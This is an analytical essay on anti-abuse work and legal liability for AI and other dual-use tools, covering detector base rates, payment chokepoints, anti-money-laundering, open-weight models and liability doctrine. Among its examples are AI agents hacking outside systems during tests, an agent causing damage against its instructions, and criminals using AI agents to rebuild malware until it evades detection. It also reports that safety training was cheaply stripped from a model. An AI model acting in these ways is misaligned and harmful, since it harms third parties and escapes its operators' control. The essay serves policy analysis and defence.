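Each team usually sees only part of a crime, so sharing information matters a great deal. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, one of the services the scammers used to talk to their targets. It banned the accounts and gave other companies and the authorities indicators, traces such as web addresses that help them recognise the same scammers.

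Competing email companies share information through the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry body founded in 2004. They compare attacks in private and agree on working practices, such as how to pass users' spam complaints back to the company that sent the message. M3AAWG has no legal powers, so it relies on its members' trust and willingness to act.

Banks have a legal channel as well. A financial intelligence unit is a public office that collects reports of suspicious transactions, analyses them and passes the results to investigators. The international Egmont Group has 182 of these units as members, including FinCEN in the US. Information flows in both directions. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it asked financial institutions to search their records for 6,883 suspects, and they reported 64,259 matches.

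Speed matters most when money has just left an account. In the same year, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in thefts to FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, which asks foreign units to help stop the transfers. Its partners froze half of the stolen money, and victims got back $95.5 million, or about 26%.

### Why accurate detectors still flag mostly honest people

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 990 malicious accounts and 99,990 honest ones, so only about one flag in 100 is correct. If a person spends ten minutes on each flag, the review will take nearly 17,000 hours, about a year's work for nine full-time staff.

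The problem is the base rate, the share of all accounts that are malicious. Detecting every malicious account would catch only ten more, while reducing false alarms would help far more.

| Detector | Malicious accounts caught | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 0.1% false alarms | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 0.01% false alarms | 990 | about 1,000 | 50% |
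| 1% false alarms, followed by an AI review | about 940 | about 5,000 | 16% |

The last row assumes an AI reviewer looks at every flagged account, clears 95% of the honest ones and keeps 95% of the malicious ones flagged. People then have about 5,940 cases to check instead of 100,980, but the service misses about 60 malicious accounts instead of ten. The calculation also assumes the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's, which is unlikely if both rely on similar language models.

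Teams can do better by looking for connections between accounts instead of judging each one separately. Researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers and learned to recognise the patterns each seller left when registering accounts. Their detector was wrong about six of every 100,000 accounts it flagged, and Twitter used it to find millions more. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were already suspended on delivery. Two weeks later, the figure had fallen to 50% because the sellers had begun to adapt.

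Connections matter even more when AI writes the messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of dating apps whose operators used the company's Claude model to play thousands of fake people. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play and didn't show that the apps were charging users who thought they were talking to real people. A filter that checks one message at a time would have little chance of detecting this.

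### When both sides automate

Investigators use AI too. *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes OpenAI calling AI a "force multiplier" for its teams, which had produced ten case studies in three months. This is the company's own description, not a measurement, and the number of case studies does not show how many attackers the teams missed.

AI has also made it harder to decide which cases to investigate first. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Technical skill used to be a useful warning sign, but its correlation with the rest of the risk score was only 0.28. The most dangerous users stood out more by what they asked for, especially help with moving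 through a network they had already broken into. The rise is only suggestive, because Anthropic devised the score, Claude did some of the grading, and better detection may explain part of the change.

Attackers gain most from automation when it makes a ban or a detection easy to overcome. Security companies used to set spies back by learning to recognise their malicious software, because somebody then had to rewrite it. Anthropic describes a group, probably linked to Russian intelligence, that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its tools. If so, the agents changed and rebuilt the tools until they went undetected. In principle, this cycle can run faster than defenders can write new detections.

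Users can also prepare replacement accounts before they are banned. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Alibaba was using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into its own models. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind such accounts, and it can demand proof of identity from users it finds suspicious. But another group described in the same report sent victims to a fake verification page that passed their details to a real one. After the victims completed the real identity check, the criminals took over the verified session.

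Attackers can use automated enforcement to silence people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wrote reports on campaigns against dissidents. According to the user, operators provoked one dissident into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that the operators had sent the complaints, but X had restricted his account. The user also mentioned AI-generated screenshots as false evidence. A team that lets AI handle complaints without human review could silence the people it is meant to protect, so suspended users need a quick way to appeal to a person.

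Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so these case studies show what attackers can do but not how often they do it. They do suggest that a team will struggle if it relies on banning accounts or recognising known tools, because AI makes both accounts and tools easier to replace. Early access to new models might help defenders automate sooner, but teams also need to target something that attackers cannot replace so easily.

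### The banks behind spam

The best evidence that such chokepoints exist comes from *Click Trajectories* (2011), a study of what happens after someone clicks on a spam advertisement. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months of 2010 and placed more than 100 orders for the drugs, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software that the spam advertised.

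One order for pills began with an email from a network of hijacked computers. The email linked to a website with servers in China and Brazil, and a payment page in Turkey took the card details. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

Levchenko and colleagues could identify the seller's bank for 76 purchases and found only 13 banks. Three of those banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by spam volume.

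A good chokepoint must be hard for attackers to replace, even if few companies provide the service. One company had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but a spammer could buy a new domain elsewhere for less than a dollar. Web hosting was also easy to replace because thousands of companies offered it. A new bank was much harder to find, because few banks knowingly accepted sellers who advertised through spam, and opening an account involved fees, checks and delays.

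In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tested whether pressure on the banks worked. They followed 40 sales networks for two years while drug and software companies began to use a new complaints process.

1. A company places an undercover order for a fake version of its own product.
2. It sends the evidence to Visa or Mastercard, which identifies the seller's bank.
3. The card network tells the bank to deal with the seller or risk a fine. In the worst case, the bank can lose the right to serve merchants at all.

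McCoy and colleagues recorded what happened to a network's next purchase after one of its merchant accounts stopped working.

| Next purchase | After a complaint (48 accounts) | Without a complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks. Changing banks was expensive because banks often held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who left in disgrace could lose more than $1 million. But overall, complaints made little difference to whether sales stopped altogether.

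Counterfeit software was the exception. One large manufacturer pursued every network that sold it and complained about each new account they opened. Six of the 16 software accounts that received complaints closed with no further successful purchases, compared with eight of the 44 that received none. The numbers are small, but messages from the sellers support them. One seller wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for counterfeit software, and a week later reported that all the networks had closed.

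Pressure on banks hurt even the drug sellers who survived it. To keep out undercover buyers, some began to phone new customers or demand photo ID, which also drove away real customers. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were now going through.

Switching to another form of payment was not easy either. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) studied the leaked database of vDOS, a service that people paid to knock websites offline. When vDOS lost access to PayPal, it turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payments were unlikely to follow.

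Payment chokepoints work best against businesses that need ordinary customers. They should still work when AI writes more and better advertisements, because the seller needs a way to take the money. They do much less against a gang that demands ransoms in cryptocurrency, and almost nothing against a spy or someone who only wants to cause damage.

### The low yield of mass reporting

Banks also look for criminals among all their customers, with much less impressive results. US law requires them to report every cash transaction above $10,000 and any transaction they find suspicious. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN received 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports.

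GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). GAO notes that the $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972 and has never risen with inflation. A threshold that kept up with inflation would have cut the number of reports filed each year by at least 90%.

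Suspicious activity reports are more useful because somebody has made a judgement about each one. In 2025, 11.7% of new investigations by the US tax agency's criminal arm began with a bank's report, usually of suspicious activity. FinCEN also points out that 88.6% of these investigations had at least one report about the main suspect. That is weaker evidence that the reports are useful, since a suspect who handles a lot of cash will often have reports on file whether or not anyone needed them.

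*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) gives the harshest estimate, that anti-money-laundering policies have an effect of less than 0.1% on criminal finances. Pol estimates, in a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), that authorities worldwide intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. He warns that the data are poor and the findings cannot be definitive. His comparison also leaves out any crime that the rules deter.

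Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) is more moderate, concluding that the US system is obviously better than having no rules, but expensive and "far from effective". The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, found that countries with strong compliance did not necessarily have less illegal activity.

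Incentives probably explain part of the problem. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025. A bank may be penalized for missing a criminal but loses only a little time by filing a useless report. Investigators then have more to read, and honest customers lose privacy and sometimes their accounts. Judge and Kashyap argue that a system eventually has to trade effectiveness against civil liberties and access to banking, although they think the US could improve a lot before reaching that point.

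The spam researchers avoided the base-rate problem of mass reporting by starting with known crimes and working back to the banks. A law that made AI companies report every suspicious conversation would probably have that problem, because students, novelists and security staff also ask about crime and greatly outnumber criminals. A law would be more useful if it required companies to report confirmed serious cases and let investigators ask them about particular suspects.

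### Models that nobody watches

An AI company's anti-abuse team needs to be able to see what users do and cut them off. It can do both when the company runs the model on its own servers. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model in June 2026. The team has neither ability when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer. RUSI cites researchers who removed the safety training from a small version of Meta's Llama 3 in about five minutes, for less than a dollar.

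RUSI notes that most documented misuse so far has involved models that companies host. This is weak evidence that criminals prefer hosted models, because those companies keep records and publish reports, while private use leaves no comparable record. The published cases would look much the same even if private misuse were common.

OpenAI found one example by accident. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports described a much larger effort with hundreds of staff and privately run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

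The refusal did not stop the campaign, but the campaign still had to reach people through social media. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. OpenAI found that the surviving posts attracted very little attention, and no video on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views. Poor material may explain the low engagement just as well as good enforcement does. The platforms' teams could act without knowing which model had written the posts.

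Companies that host open-weight models for others could also check for abuse. RUSI reviewed the public documents of five such companies and found that none described a compulsory safety filter on all requests and answers, though some offered optional filters. The companies may do more than they publish, but an attacker can look for the one that does least, much as robocallers look for a careless phone company.

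People who want to avoid these companies have to supply their own computing power. RUSI estimates that the equipment for one leading open-weight model costs £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. A cloud company that rents it out can try to identify the customer and trace the payment, even if it cannot see what the model is doing. This gives defenders a temporary advantage at best, because a large criminal gang can already afford the rent, smaller models run on much cheaper machines, and stolen accounts let attackers use other people's computers.

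Investigators will therefore often have to work backwards from the harm, using payment records, rented servers and seized computers. RUSI wants the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals routinely use them. Banks and the security teams of likely targets can still do most of their work, because they look for strange payments or intruders rather than for a particular AI model. However, they step in later, so they are much more useful against fraud than against an attack that does irreversible damage within minutes.

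### Who should pay for anti-abuse work

A company that cuts its anti-abuse team saves money immediately, while much of the resulting harm falls on other people. Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2024 that X had cut its trust and safety staff by 30% worldwide after Elon Musk bought the company. X also took 20% longer to respond to users' reports of hateful posts. The cuts may not be the only reason, but they left fewer people to review the reports.

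Some companies also earn money from the customers they should be investigating. McCoy and colleagues found that an ordinary shop might pay less than 2% of its sales for card processing, while a high-risk seller might pay 10% or more. A firm that specialises in risky sellers therefore loses its best customers if it checks them properly.

AI companies have a different conflict of interest. Anthropic's threat report covers spies, fraudsters and seven Chinese AI developers that copied the company's models. The copying is a commercial threat to Anthropic and may also be a safety problem. The company decides how to divide its investigators' time between these threats and which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot check the cases it leaves out.

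The case for public funding is strongest for work that benefits everyone but earns nobody much money. WhatsApp paid for the investigation that gave OpenAI its investigative lead, and the scammers' targets benefited whether or not they used either product. No company has both the records and a commercial reason to investigate private misuse of open-weight models. Independent research can also produce valuable findings cheaply. Levchenko and colleagues spent no more than $277 with any one sales network, and their study helped show card companies where to apply pressure.

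Government funding could replace what profitable companies would have spent anyway, and it might come with demands for access to private messages. Governments could limit both problems by paying for shared investigators, independent audits and help for small organisations, while large companies continue to pay for their own teams. Making those companies bear more of the losses from fraud would give them a stronger reason to keep their teams fully staffed.

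## Does liability make the makers and carriers of dual-use tools more careful?

The risk of having to pay damages can lead a company to spend more on safety, including on anti-abuse staff it might otherwise cut. How well this works depends on who has to pay, what the victim has to prove and whether the defendant has the money.

### Negligence, strict liability and secondary liability

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under it, a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a filter would remove a 1% yearly chance that an AI company's product causes $500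 million in damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so skipping the filter is negligent if the filter costs $1 million a year but not if it costs $10 million.

The economic case for negligence liability is that it encourages companies to take precautions worth their cost. But a company that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that still happens, so this liability gives it no reason to sell less of a dangerous product or to invent a precaution that no court would have expected.

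Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts adopted this rule in the 1960s, partly because manufacturers know more about their products than customers do and can spread the cost of accidents through prices. Higher prices also lead people to buy less of a dangerous product. But the victim has to show that the maker built the product wrongly, designed it badly or left out a necessary warning. Many courts judge a design by asking whether a safer one was practical, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless. A kitchen knife isn't defective just because a murderer can use it, so strict liability often does little about deliberate misuse.

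Secondary liability makes someone pay for another person's wrongdoing, usually because they helped with it. The wrongdoer may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, while an intermediary can sometimes stop the harm easily, as could the banks that handled payments for goods advertised by spam. But liability may also lead intermediaries to cut off too many honest customers. An internet provider that earns a few hundred dollars a year from a household, and could owe $100,000 for one pirated song, has good reason to disconnect anyone who attracts a complaint.

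There is little evidence that liability makes products safer. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell reviewed research on small aircraft, cars and the whooping cough vaccine, and found no good evidence that lawsuits had made these products safer. They argued that regulators and customers already give the makers of widely sold products strong reasons to be careful. A 1994 law ended American manufacturers' liability for most accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely once an aircraft passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care.

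Lawsuits can also drive useful products off the market. In the 1980s several companies stopped making the whooping cough vaccine as claims against them rose. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault.

These findings apply only partly to AI misuse. A pilot can avoid an aircraft with a bad record or fly more carefully, but someone who loses money to an AI-written scam may never have bought anything from the company that made the model. Customers' choices do much less to protect people who aren't customers, which makes the case for liability stronger.

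### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. If an AI company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $5 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so it can expect to pay at most $0.5 billion a year, and other people bear at least 90% of the expected harm.

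Suppose a precaution that costs $2 billion a year would remove the risk. It would be well worth the money for society, but the company would spend four times as much as it could save. The company's real saving would probably be even smaller, because its value would collapse after a catastrophe and its shareholders are not personally liable for its debts.

A negligence rule can work better than strict liability here. For example, a precaution might cost $400 million a year and spare society $2.5 billion a year by halving the risk. The table shows what the company can expect to pay each year.

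| Rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $500 million in damages | $400 million for the precaution and $250 million in damages |
| Negligence | $500 million in damages | $400 million for the precaution |

The company saves money by skipping the precaution under strict liability, but a negligence rule makes the precaution worth buying because a careful company owes nothing. Negligence loses this advantage if courts can't tell which precautions were reasonable for a new technology, or if the precaution costs more than $500 million.

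The same company could easily pay the damages from a $10 million fraud, so for large companies the judgment-proof problem mainly concerns catastrophic misuse. A start-up with $5 million in the bank would be unable to pay in full for much smaller losses.

### Gun makers and the federal shield

Guns are a good test of liability for misuse because they work as designed when criminals use them. From 1998, dozens of American cities and counties sued gun makers, arguing that careless distribution was arming criminals. Before any city had won, the suits led Smith & Wesson to agree with the Clinton administration in March 2000 to fit locks to its guns and make its dealers follow a code of conduct. Gun owners boycotted the company for accepting these precautions, and the other large manufacturers didn't follow its example.

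Congress stopped most such suits in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico's Gun Lawsuit* (Obermeier, Faucette and Nolette, 2025) describes the Act as a response to the litigation. The Act protects gun companies from most claims over criminals' misuse of their products. Victims can still sue, for example, over a defective gun or over harm caused by a company knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns.

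Families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 relied on the marketing exception to sue Remington, arguing that its advertising for the rifle used in the attack broke Connecticut's unfair trade practices law. The state's supreme court let the claim proceed in 2019, and the families settled for $73 million in February 2022. Remington had gone bankrupt by then, so its insurers paid. No court decided whether the advertising contributed to the killings, so the case shows that a suit can get past the liability shield but not that it would win at trial.

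In 2021, Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor, accusing them of aiding illegal sales to traffickers who supplied its drug cartels. According to Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*, whose author had signed a brief supporting Mexico, a district court dismissed most of the case in 2022, but an appeals court revived part of it in 2024. The appeals judges imagined a manufacturer supplying a dealer with ten guns that end up with ten customers, eight of them well-known cartel agents. They reasoned that the manufacturer is helping with the crime if it keeps filling the dealer's orders and adjusts its advertising to appeal to the cartel.

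In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion, which accepts that some dealers sell to traffickers and that the manufacturers know this. But Mexico had not named the dealers or any particular illegal sale, and the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers. Kagan wrote that a company aids a crime only if it takes part in the crime and wants to bring it about, and that failing to stop the crime is rarely enough.

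She contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that had supplied morphine to a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Direct Sales sold this doctor at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, or about 300 times as much morphine. It also gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the authorities had warned it that it was supplying lawbreaking doctors. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld its conviction.

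Justice Jackson thought the main problem was that Mexico wanted judges to regulate the industry. She concluded that Mexico was objecting to practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit" (quoted in Howe, 2025, *Justices reject Mexico’s suit against gun manufacturers*). The Court did not decide whether the gun makers had been negligent, because the 2005 Act rules out ordinary negligence claims. AI companies have no equivalent federal protection, so a victim of AI misuse could still argue negligence. Aiding and abetting would be harder to prove, because Kagan's reasoning draws on general principles that apply well beyond guns.

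### Social networks and internet providers

Online services have had federal protection from liability for longer than gun makers. In the early 1990s a court found that the online service CompuServe was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter it had carried without reviewing it. In 1995 another court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy did remove some posts. Together, the rulings put a service at greater legal risk if it tried to control abuse. Congress addressed this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provides and protects services that remove offensive material in good faith.

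The legal shield let companies build anti-abuse teams without becoming liable for every post the teams missed, but it also protects companies that make little effort to stop abuse. A book chapter listed by the International Center for Law & Economics proposes keeping the shield only for platforms that use "reasonable best-available technology" to filter what people post.

Section 230 may not protect AI companies when their own models cause harm. It covers information from "another" provider, whereas a chatbot generates its own answers. Justice Gorsuch suggested at a hearing in 2023 that such output might not be protected, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on this.

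The US Supreme Court has twice considered what online companies must do when they know that criminals use their services. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They said the companies knew that the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money but failed to remove it. The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, it described their relationship with the group as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", the same as their relationship with other users.

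*Cox v. Sony* (2026) concerned a company that knew much more about particular customers. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that in 2013 and 2014, record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices that subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite warnings. Over those two years it disconnected 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, a total of about $1 billion.

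On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement, a form of secondary liability in copyright law. Seven justices held that a service provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. It isn't enough that a provider kept serving particular customers it knew were infringing.

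Ochoa criticises the majority for overlooking the difference between a product and a service. In 1984 the Court protected Sony from liability for selling video recorders, but Sony had no further contact with its customers and could not tell which of them were breaking the law. Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could disconnect them. Open-weight AI models are like Sony's recorders in this respect, while hosted models are like Cox's service.

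There was also a good reason not to make Cox disconnect people. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026) notes that several people may share one internet address, and that a provider can't tell which of them downloaded a song. A strict rule could cut off a whole family because of one teenager's downloads. But the ruling leaves providers with little incentive to act against infringement. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but warned that providers no longer face a realistic prospect of liability "regardless of what they know about their users' activity".

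The decision covers only contributory liability for copyright. It did not settle vicarious liability, which can apply to someone who profits from infringement they could have controlled. Ochoa predicts that defendants will also use the decision in trademark cases, and some lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Will Also Benefit From ISPs’ High Court Copyright Win* (2026) think it will protect other online platforms. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, can imagine lawyers citing it in disputes over AI systems that don't behave as their designers intended.

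Those are predictions, and even within copyright law it isn't clear how the rule applies to AI. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) expects AI companies to argue that they have not encouraged users to infringe. Copyright owners can reply that AI companies make choices that shape what their models produce, whereas Cox only supplied an internet connection. The same reply could help someone suing an AI company after a criminal attacked their computer with AI-written code. Because the model wrote the code, the company would find it harder to claim that its own role was passive.

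### Rules that moved losses without lawsuits

Card networks changed their rules on who paid for fraud, without going to court. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually covered the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in an American shop. Shops therefore had little reason to buy terminals that read chips, which are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes. Under the new rules, the loss from a counterfeit copy of a chip card fell on the shop's side if the shop could not read chips. The bank still paid if it had not issued a chip card. Nobody had to prove negligence, because the loss went to whichever side had the older technology.

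Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at American shops that had switched to chips was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. But chips do not protect online purchases, where the buyer only types in a number. A Federal Reserve study found that fraud in face-to-face card payments fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud in remote payments rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Total card fraud rose slightly. Online shopping was also growing, so criminals moving from shops to websites can't explain the whole increase in remote fraud. Still, the new rules protected shops better than they protected the payment system as a whole.

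Britain has done something similar for scams in which a criminal persuades someone to send money from their own account, for example by pretending to be their bank. Banks often refused to refund these payments because the customer had approved them. Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. This gives the receiving bank more reason to look for criminals among its own customers than it had when only the victim lost money. Banks can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

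In the rule's first months, victims got back almost 90% of the money they lost in the scams it covers. Its effect on fraud is less clear. The trade body UK Finance counted 8% fewer of these scams in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses were 12% higher. Reimbursement might make some customers less careful. The rule doesn't cover social networks, where many of these scams begin, so they pay nothing even when they could remove the fraudulent advertisement.

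Both rules should still work fairly well as AI spreads. A bank can work out who owes what from its payment records, without knowing whether the scammer used a chatbot or which company made it. The rules suit frequent losses that are measurable in money and that regulated companies can afford to pay, but an attack on a hospital or a water supply has none of these features.

### What a victim of AI misuse would have to prove

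Someone who sues an AI company over misuse usually has to show that the harm probably wouldn't have happened without the company's model. If an attacker's chance of success is 10% without the model and 15% with it, the chance that a successful attack depended on the model is one in three (5/15), so the victim loses. If the model raises the attacker's chance to 30% instead, that figure is two in three (20/30), and the victim could win full damages. A model that made thousands of attacks 50% more likely to succeed could therefore cause a third of the successful ones without its maker paying for any of them.

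Courts may also decide that the criminal's deliberate act was the real cause, unless the company should have foreseen it. This is less of an obstacle to liability when an AI agent does the damage without a criminal's help. In 2026, agents from several AI companies hacked outside systems during tests. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) describes these incidents as closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. The companies had chosen and supervised the tests, and no outside criminal was involved.

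American courts are still deciding whether AI software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had been using its chatbot, killed himself. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

Open-weight models make it much harder for victims to prove their case. When a company hosts a model, a court can order it to hand over records of what the attacker asked. A person who runs a model privately may leave no such records, and the victim may never learn which model it was. The developer can also argue that somebody else removed the safeguards. That argument is fairly weak if the developer knew how cheaply people could remove them, but the victim still has to trace the harm back to the model.

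Liability can affect an open-weight developer's decision to publish a model, but the developer can't repair or withdraw copies afterwards. Strict liability might therefore lead to better testing before release. It might also discourage useful releases, because a developer that gives a model away earns little from its use but could have to pay for all the harm it causes.

Even a victim who can prove all this may be unable to collect damages. A foreign developer might have no assets in the victim's country, and courts in the developer's home country might refuse to enforce the judgment. A bankrupt developer may have no money left to pay. The victim could instead sue a local business that used the model, but this is fair only if that business could have prevented the harm.

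A new EU directive on product liability deals with several of these difficulties. It applies to products newly placed on the market from 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Judges can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a judge can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, unless the company proves otherwise. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU.

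The directive will still do little for most victims of AI-assisted crime. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses, so someone who sends money to a scammer cannot claim for it, and businesses cannot claim at all. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for the result. In most cases, a manufacturer can also avoid paying if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may be common for AI, because developers often can't explain how their systems behave.

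### Punitive damages for warning accidents

None of these rules helps if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for, or if it kills the people who would have sued. To get around this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts use smaller accidents to make AI companies pay for the risk of larger ones.

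Suppose a company's AI agent ignores its instructions and causes $100 million in damage, and the evidence suggests that the same failure could have caused a catastrophe. Weil would make the company compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe it risked. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them even when the company's conduct was neither. He would also treat the development of the most dangerous systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that victims would not have to prove negligence.

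The company in the earlier example creates $5 billion of expected harm a year and can expect to pay at most $0.5 billion of it. Punitive damages would have to make up the other $4.5 billion a year. The required size of each award depends on how often warning accidents happen.

| Yearly chance of a warning accident | Punitive damages needed per accident | Could a company worth $500 billion pay? |
|---|---|---|
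| 1 in 2 | $9 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 10 | $45 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $450 billion | Barely |
| 1 in 1,000 | $4.5 trillion | No |

The scheme therefore works only for dangers that usually give some warning. It could cover an agent that repeatedly causes small accidents before a large one. It would do much less about a model that helps someone make a pathogen if the first successful attempt is itself the catastrophe.

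US constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensation. An award of $45 billion for an accident that caused $100 million in damage would be 450 times the compensation. A statute could set how courts calculate the award, but it could not override the constitutional limit.

A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and experts disagree about such probabilities by factors of a thousand or more. Weil's best answer is that the present system in effect charges companies nothing for the uncompensated risk, so even a rough estimate could be an improvement. A harder objection to answer is that huge awards would encourage companies to hide small accidents, which are what regulators and other developers most need to hear about. Punitive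 damages would work better alongside a duty to report accidents and protection for employees who reveal them.

Other critics want less liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes that governments license private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This could give companies clearer rules than jury verdicts would, but it relies on the certifying bodies staying strict with the companies that pay them.

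### The American dispute over liability shields

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed any liability exemption for AI companies when he testified to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September 2026. Bracken (2026) reports in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* that Bessent thinks the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He urged both houses of Congress not to give the companies "a blank check on liability".

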